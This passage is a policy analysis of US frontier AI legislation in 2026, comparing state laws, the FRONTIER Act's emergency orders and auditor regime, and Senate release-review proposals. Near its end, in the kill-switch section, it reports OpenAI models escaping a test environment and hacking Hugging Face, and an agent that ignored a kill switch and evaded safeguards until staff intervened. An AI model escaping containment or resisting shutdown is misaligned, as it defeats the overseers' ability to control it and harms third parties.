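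Levi and colleagues nevertheless call the laws an "emerging patchwork", and the duplication does have drawbacks. If a large developer failed to report one incident, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a later failure, the total could reach $7 million. The three agencies may also interpret the same words differently. New York's regulator can already write its own rules and consider new reporting requirements, so the states' requirements could diverge even if legislators don't amend the laws.

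More states may also pass frontier laws. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. A frontier bill pending in Michigan would decide which models to cover by spending on computing power instead of a threshold of 10^26 operations. If it passed in that form, a model could be covered in one state but not in another. The case for a national rule is therefore stronger when based on the laws states may pass than on those they have now.

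### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out rules before Congress imposes them on the whole country. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made this point at the same panel as Schruers. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. CSIS finds some support for his view, because the most demanding state proposals failed while versions closer to what companies already did became law and then served as models for federal bills.

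The experiment has produced few results so far, however. California's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If Congress imposed a ceiling in 2027, it would cancel the country's only mandatory frontier audits before anyone could learn whether they worked.

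Even then, it may be hard to tell what the audits achieved. Researchers would normally compare companies in a state that requires audits with companies in a state that doesn't. But a developer that sells nationwide has to comply with Illinois law, and its audit covers the same models it offers in Texas. There may be no similar unaudited developers to compare it with, so researchers would have to compare the same companies before and after the rule.

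The other argument is that states provide a backstop while Congress does nothing. The Daily Herald reported that before signing SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation. State laws also stay in force when the president changes, unlike the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. But state officials cannot block a dangerous release, so these laws are a weak backstop against one. They mainly give the public and regulators information that developers might otherwise keep private.

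Some defenders of state power are willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic dangers that cross state lines. On November 22, the National Governors Association proposed a similar division, with federal oversight of national and international risks and state control over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 mostly address risks that such a division would assign to the federal government.

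The line would be harder to draw for other state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of chatbots. A state rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public looks like regulation of use, but a rule that requires changes to the underlying model's training looks like regulation of development. A court might have to sort the parts of a single law into those two groups.

EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to copy the strongest state protections and leave any direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. That would give developers a common standard without first removing the rules already in force. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would originally have barred new state duties in some of the same areas, but its Democratic co-sponsor proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand.

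## The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the secretary of commerce explicit power to stop a frontier model, subject to time limits, a hearing and court review. It would also require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and open their records to outside reviewers. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill on CAISI, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

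*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Since then Trahan has begun revising the bill without Obernolte's agreement. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three groups. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending.

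| Duty | All frontier developers | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model by the day of release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register, and publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its framework | No | Yes | Yes |
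| Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | No | No | Yes |

The spending test covers some companies that have few duties under the state laws. A start-up that earned $100 million over three years but spent $2 billion would be a large developer under the bill, while California, New York and Illinois would exempt it from most duties because its yearly revenue is under $500 million. But a company must meet both tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and never need an IVO. He wants either test to be enough. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

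The commerce secretary would choose a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive the reports. The safety frameworks closely resemble those in the state laws, but the under secretary would also set minimum requirements for them and review those requirements every year, which no state does. To show why minimum requirements matter, Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

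The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Any theft of a frontier model's weights counts, and so does any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone could die or be seriously injured. Members of the public can submit reports too. A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The US attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, as can any state attorney general who has opted in to the reporting system.

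The bill does not protect whistleblowers. An earlier draft from June would have banned retaliation against workers who report violations of federal AI law. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought that section added little, because state laws already protect such reports. The section would not have helped an employee who revealed a serious danger that broke no law. The sponsors dropped it when they divided the draft among several committees, so the omission may reflect committee jurisdiction more than policy. State whistleblower protections should survive, because the bill's preemption clause covers what developers must disclose and does not mention their employees.

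### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It differs from them in an important way on cyberattacks.

The federal list of weapons includes cyber weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model through each step is therefore more likely to meet the federal definition than the state ones, which depend on a lack of human oversight. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether code that exploits a single software flaw would count.

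The bill also sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In other words, a model passes if

expected benefit > chance of catastrophe × size of the harm.

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $30 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but the definition wouldn't clearly require it, because the model already passes. A rule that also required any safeguard worth more than its cost would fix this, but it would still let a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one.

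### How an IVO would assess a developer

To get a licence, an IVO gives the under secretary a plan setting out the tests and methods it will use, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. Each very large developer then picks a licensed IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. King compares the yearly audit to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the IVO's assessment to judging whether the essay's arguments are sound.

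The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad one. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO has another week to judge whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

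Between regular reports, the IVO must tell both of them within seven days if new information undermines an earlier favourable finding. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about what happens when a developer rejects the IVO's advice and the danger is not imminent. Bullock noted that under the June draft, a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to do anything meaningful about the findings. The introduced bill only partly solves this problem. A developer can be penalised for a missing or misleading response, but none of the listed penalties is for declining a recommendation. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could solve the rest of the problem. But Bullock warned that courts have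 been sceptical of agencies that claim new powers based on broad instructions from Congress.

### One model from training to release

If the bill were fully in force, a very large developer that started training a model in January would need to have registered with the Commerce Department beforehand, and its published framework would need to cover the new model.

In April the company's engineers begin using the model to write software. The company does not have to tell the public about it yet, but its next quarterly summary must cover the risks of this internal use. The IVO can also ask to examine the model. If a thief copied the weights that month, the company would have to report the theft within 72 hours of learning about it.

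In June the company gives the model to 50 software firms so that they can repair their products. This preview probably counts as a release under the bill, because the firms are using the model for their own work. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count. The company must publish its report on the model by the first day of the preview. If it has bound the firms to confidentiality for security reasons, it can send the report to the under secretary instead and publish it when it opens the model more widely.

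In August the company compares its test results with the thresholds in its framework and decides to launch. It doesn't need permission from the IVO or the government. If the IVO's regular reports are due in May and November, the first one after the launch could arrive three months later. The IVO can report sooner, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but the company doesn't have to wait for either.

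If the company later publishes the model's weights, it must publish another report, because the bill treats this as a substantial modification. The bill has no separate safety test for open-weight releases.

The bill requires no waiting period for an ordinary release. This limits the harm from delay, but it also means only the developer's own framework or an emergency order would prevent a dangerous launch.

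### The emergency order

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but wouldn't need the under secretary's agreement.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because a catastrophic risk is already defined as a risk of harm, this can be read broadly to cover any model that could foreseeably help someone cause a catastrophe, even if nobody expects an attack for months. A narrow reading would require the harm itself to be close. A secretary who adopted the broad reading could use the emergency power for a model that should go through ordinary review.

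The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any corrective action that would solve the problem. It lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

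The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary designates, runs the hearing, so the official who issued the order also controls the first review of it.

To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

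A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the emergency power or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a claim that the secretary punished a company for its political views by using a valid power.

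Congress receives a copy of every order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's answers. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A stranger who has already downloaded the weights is not acting together with the developer, so the order would probably not bind that person.

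The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried, the developer could go straight to court.

### The June order under these rules

Under the bill, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to show that Claude Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the facts behind the June 12 order might not have met that test. He would not have needed to treat access to the model as an export.

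The bill covers assistance with weapons only if that assistance "is not publicly available". Anthropic had found that other companies' public models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, so it could have argued that Fable 5 gave attackers no help they couldn't get elsewhere. Commerce could have replied that a separate exclusion, for information people can already find, applies only if the source is "other than a foundation model". On that reading, help from a rival AI model might not count as publicly available. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and its decision would matter in many later cases because leading models often have similar abilities.

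The bill would also have required Lutnick to explain in writing why the restrictions were necessary and what Anthropic could do to end them. His actual letter explained neither. He would also have had to give prior notice or explain in writing why there was no time for it. The bill sets no minimum notice period, though, so a few hours might have been enough.

The bill would have let Lutnick restrict only certain uses or users, though it wouldn't have forced him to start with a narrow order. He would have had to lift the order for any use that was not dangerous. Anthropic could have applied on the first day to restore Mythos 5 for the organizations using it to defend their systems.

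If Lutnick had served a provisional order on June 12 and Anthropic had responded the next day, these would have been the deadlines:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Congress receives the order | June 15 |
| Lutnick decides whether to lift the order, on Anthropic's application | June 27 |
| Lutnick decides the case after a hearing | July 13 |
| The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | July 20 |

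Under the bill, the order could have lasted until July 27 if Anthropic had not asked for a hearing. The actual order ended on June 30, almost two weeks before the bill's deadline for a decision after a hearing. The bill's timetable would therefore not have guaranteed a faster end to the shutdown, and no judge could have ruled on the evidence in those 18 days. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, could not have challenged the order at that stage. In this respect the bill would have given companies less protection than they had in June. Letting a judge review a provisional order after a week or two would fix this and still let the government act quickly.

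Commerce could not lawfully have used an export-control letter to get around these rules if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reason. But it might have given a different reason, such as keeping the technology away from foreign militaries. Whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on why officials act, and courts are often reluctant to question the government's stated national security reasons.

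The bill would probably have made less difference to OpenAI, which delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. Officials could still ask a developer to wait, but OpenAI would have found it easier to refuse because it would have known which power the government could use against it and what the government would have to prove.

### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier version on June 4 as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It ran to 269 pages and also dealt with subjects such as education, jobs and research. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows how its rules for frontier models differed from the July bill:

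| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Two groups, based on revenue and spending |
| Who needs an IVO | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency order | No | Yes |
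| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | None |

The draft's treatment of state law drew the most opposition. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it on June 16. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of its broad preemption of state law. He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal ones.

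The July bill comes much closer to that exchange, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which left out the bill's opponents. But several of the people quoted there had criticized the draft and still wanted changes.

The sponsors added the emergency power after the government shut down Anthropic's models without such a power. They also removed CAISI from the licensing system and cut the $100 million a year the draft would have authorized for it. King thinks CAISI could still develop testing methods for the government and the IVOs to share, and urges Congress to fund that work separately.

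### What happens to state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

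Section 9 has no end date, so this preemption would last until Congress changed it. Accounts of the bill differ on this point, probably because of the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) correctly reported that the draft would block state laws for three years. When the sponsors introduced the new bill, they narrowed the preemption and dropped the time limit. Saxena mentioned the three-year limit after that, in a September article that discussed both versions.

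It is also uncertain whether the bill would displace existing state laws, because King describes it as taking precedence over "new" ones. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such rules, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. A state could argue in court that existing duties are not new. Congress could avoid that lawsuit by listing the laws it means to displace.

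The part on incident reporting may also block more state rules than the federal duties replace. It covers safety and security incidents involving "an AI model" and does not mention the 10^26 threshold. A state might therefore be unable to require reports from the developer of a smaller model, even though that developer would not have to report to the federal government either. But the section's heading refers to frontier AI, so a court might read this part more narrowly.

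The clause could block part of a state law and leave the rest in force. Utah's HB 286, which failed, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for some chatbots, publish plans to protect children. Section 9 would block the requirements for general safety plans and incident reports, but probably not the requirement for child-protection plans.

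### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. It would change Section 9 to set a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also require developers to report more safety incidents, and that it would set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The July bill covers internal use in general but has no specific rules for this practice.

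Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Obernolte has long supported preemption, and the July bill's uniform rules were a large part of what he gained from the compromise. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without him in January. But to become law over President Trump's objection, the bill would need dozens of Republican votes, which would be harder to find without a Republican sponsor.

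Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear how the floor would work. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Congress could assign that decision to a court or the under secretary, and could have them compare either whole laws or individual provisions. If they compared individual provisions, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while a state with a 48-hour deadline could keep it.

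At first, the change might matter less than the argument over it suggests. The July bill already matches the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois and requires yearly audits, as Illinois does. Its maximum penalties can be higher than the states' because they accumulate daily. A floor would mainly protect stricter laws that states pass later, which are also the laws that worry the industry most.

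### Objections and replies

Critics of outside audits worry that companies will choose the most lenient auditor. Bullock expects this under the Illinois law, where developers pay their auditors and the main deterrent to a lax audit is the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after a disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also pay IVOs, but the threat of lawsuits would be largely removed. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could prove willful misconduct.

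The bill relies on licences to keep IVOs honest. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if it loses its independence, or if a model it verified is found to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. King argues that reputation and the fear of losing a licence will encourage IVOs to do good work. The threat of revocation seems the more convincing incentive, because he also expects developers to avoid slow or expensive IVOs, and a thorough assessment is likely to be both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) considers how to separate the company that pays from the organization that evaluates it, by collecting money in a fund and then distributing it to IVOs. Congress could combine such a fund with the bill's licensing rules.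 If the under secretary also assigned IVOs to developers, a company could no longer choose a lenient one.

There is also no agreed way to do these assessments. Kalkar and colleagues write that much of the knowledge needed to design IVOs "does not yet exist". The bill gives the under secretary only 180 days to write licensing rules, and it lets each applicant propose its own methods. Two IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model under the bill's test of benefits against risks.

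Supporters see the lack of fixed standards as an advantage. King argues that technical rules in a statute would soon be out of date, whereas IVOs can update their methods as models change. The bill also requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether enough capable and independent IVOs exist. King's argument is a good reason to keep the details out of the statute, but the under secretary could still publish common tests that every IVO must run. The results would then be comparable, even if each IVO added its own tests.

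Developers may object to the cost, since a very large developer would need a yearly audit as well as its IVO assessments, and some of that work would overlap. Obernolte answers that the bill focuses on the largest developers, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin as saying that it targets only a "handful of companies". The cost also looks small next to what a very large developer spends on AI development, which is an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. At $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, outside reviews would add about 0.6 percent. The burden could be heavier for a small company that trains one model above the threshold, since it would face the same maximum fine of $1 million a day for a late report.

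The timing of preemption is harder to defend. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing and supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Preemption under section 9 would take effect immediately, but many of the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its rules on published frameworks that day, while the federal framework requirement could begin as late as March 1, 2028. New York and Illinois would also lose their incident-reporting rules that day, but the under secretary would have until August 28, 2027, to set up a federal reporting system. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one.

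Some protection would remain in the meantime, because the federal duty to publish a report on each new model and the secretary's emergency power would both take effect immediately. Bullock also argues that the federal government needs to start building expertise now, because no state has the resources to supervise these companies if the risks become severe. But Congress could build that expertise without interrupting protection if it let each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

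## Senate and industry proposals for federal review before release

The proposals differ mainly in who has to act before a model can reach the public. The FRONTIER Act would let developers launch an ordinary model without waiting for the government. Several senators want officials to examine the most capable models before release, and Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let officials stop a release only if a judge agreed. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

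### If the government says nothing

Under a notice rule, a developer must tell the government about a model but can then release it at any time. A waiting period requires the developer to submit the model and wait a fixed number of days before releasing it. An approval rule bans the release until officials consent, as with new drugs. With an emergency stop, the developer needs no permission, and officials or a court intervene only if they see a danger.

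| | What the developer must do first | If officials say nothing | Who must act to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the government | The release goes ahead on the developer's date | Officials, using some other power |
| Waiting period | Submit the model and wait | The release goes ahead when the time runs out | Officials, before the time runs out |
| Approval | Obtain consent | The release does not go ahead | Nobody |
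| Emergency stop | Nothing | The release goes ahead | Officials or a court, at any time |

Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1, and the testers are so short of staff that they have reached no conclusion by April 15, 45 days later. Under a 45-day waiting period, the developer can launch that day even if the model is dangerous. If the law requires approval instead, the developer has to keep waiting even if the model is safe. The choice between the two rules therefore determines whether the public or the developer bears the consequences of a slow review, which matters because CAISI has so little money.

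The details of a law can make one kind of review work like another. A waiting period works like an approval rule if officials can restart it whenever they want more information. A notice rule can also work like a waiting period if the officials notified can threaten the developer with harsher measures. OpenAI was roughly in that position when it told the government about GPT-5.6.

Requiring federal approval has had some support from both parties. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would create a program to evaluate advanced systems and give developers feedback, and the energy secretary would use the results to design a permanent framework. Most of the 2026 proposals would not require government approval for every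 release.

### The Safety Board bill

Democratic Senators Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would give an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to a frontier model before its release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on September 29.

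Access for 45 days would not by itself give anyone the legal power to hold back a model the board objected to. The developer would also need to know whether it could launch on day 46 if the board said nothing. A law has to settle both points in its text, or developers and officials will negotiate over them in private, as they did in June.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes another bill, which Warner had introduced in July. The bill would require developers to register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency each model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. It would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

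The minimum fine for 21 days is $2.1 million. A leading developer might willingly pay that to launch three weeks early, so officials would have to set the fine well above the minimum to deter it. The fine is for failing to hand over a model, so it would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that it handed over on time but that then got a bad test result.

Testers who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards and see what a thief could do with it. But each extra copy of the weights must also be protected from theft. Testing the model on the developer's own computers would avoid creating another copy, but testers would then depend on the developer for access.

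The July bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This definition would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. However, a developer may not know that its model qualifies until someone has tested it, and by then it may be too late to submit the model 21 days before the planned launch.

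In an interview by Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz says he wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. Cruz also says he wants a law on catastrophic risks, but he was negotiating a different one. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in public comments that autumn Cruz favoured a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws, which suggests he would want both in any bill.

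### A 45-day wait in a fast market

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of how capable models are. The median model to reach the top of that index has stayed there for roughly 49 days, so a 45-day wait is almost as long as a typical lead.

That does not mean the wait would cost a developer most of its lead. Suppose company A finishes a model on January 1, and company B finishes a better one 49 days later, on February 19. The effect depends on who has to wait:

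| Who waits 45 days | A launches | B launches | A's lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | January 1 | February 19 | 49 days |
| Both companies | February 15 | April 5 | 49 days |
| Only A | February 15 | February 19 | 4 days |

If the rule covers both companies, A keeps its full lead, but users get each model 45 days late. A loses almost everything it gained by finishing first if the rule doesn't cover B. A model that overtakes a leading American model within seven weeks is usually closed, because open-weight models lag by several months. Most of these closed models come from American companies that the rule would also cover. Developers would have a much stronger complaint if a foreign company caught up.

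The delay might also be shorter than 45 days. If a company already planned 30 days of final tests and could submit the model when they began, the law would add only 15 days. But if the company changed the model during those 30 days, officials would have tested a slightly different model from the one it released.

The 45-day wait does more good if defenders can use the model during it. If only officials have access, hospitals and software companies are no better prepared when the wait ends, unless the officials tell them about the flaws they find. Trusted defenders who also receive the model get 45 days to patch their systems. That is less time than many open-source projects seem to need, but more than three times the 13 days that OpenAI's partners had with GPT-5.6.

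### The Senate draft

Cruz was working on his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* in mid-September that nobody had published the text and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

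The draft would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking these steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

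Courts have long experience applying the word "reasonable" in accident cases. They often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A cheap safeguard that prevented much greater harm would probably pass that test, so the duty could require it even where the FRONTIER Act would not. But a developer may not find out whether its precautions were reasonable until after something has gone wrong. Letting the secretary ask for proof earlier would help, as long as the secretary published guidance on what to prove.

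Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, but negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. If officials can block a model without a court order, the developer has to sue while its product is off the market, but if they need an order first, the model can go on sale while the judge considers the evidence. Cruz's remark about independent judges fits either version.

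The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Those risks are central to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a group of advocacy organizations called instead for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that would let states go further. The Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause and Consumer Reports all signed it.

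*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were "at a standstill" by the end of September. Cruz said his committee could not take up the bill until after the election. In November, he told reporters he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). President Trump might veto even a bipartisan bill, since he said in September that existing laws were enough.

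### Senator Cantwell's principles

The Democratic victory in November makes Maria Cantwell of Washington the likely next chair of the Commerce Committee. On October 7, she published six principles for AI legislation. Under these principles, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as the risks changed. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that national-security experts might test whether models could help with nuclear or biological weapons, while private testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators.

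The standards would cover open-source models, which the White House's voluntary framework leaves out. They would also require closer review of models that have dangerous capabilities or might improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Developers would have to report serious incidents.

Cantwell has not yet decided how the government would enforce her proposals. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties but said the details would emerge as she turned the principles into a bill. Continuous testing makes sense because models change after release, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may still release a model that fails a test the week before launch. Cantwell could add a waiting period, an approval rule or an emergency stop to the standards.

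Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have made CAISI permanent and required it to write voluntary testing standards. The October principles go further and would make testing compulsory.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep a working way to quickly suspend them or shut them down. This could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

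The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that switch, but accounts conflict on when. Representative Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a power, used in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power to shut systems down when they cause certain catastrophic incidents. If the secretary has to wait for an incident, the bill cannot prevent a dangerous release, only limit the damage afterwards.

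A shutdown order also depends on a working kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually. That is a good reason to require companies to test their switches regularly, though a switch would not stop copies of a model whose weights have been published.

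The bill would be hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar officials from using any other law to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as written, a developer that received a homeland security order could argue that only the commerce secretary could issue it. Congress would need to give the power to one official or specify how the two powers work together.

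Lieu plans to push for the bill in the new Congress. Some lawmakers still wanted a shutdown requirement in December, according to AP. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reported the creation of an AI safety caucus on November 20, which could help such bills find sponsors. But AP found no agreement on preemption or on whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee "makes no sense", so some of the delay may come from disputes over who writes the law.

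### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would accept

Anthropic's bill has the clearest procedure of any company proposal. In October, the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft in Congress. Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use if there were an imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The government would need a judge's approval to do so.

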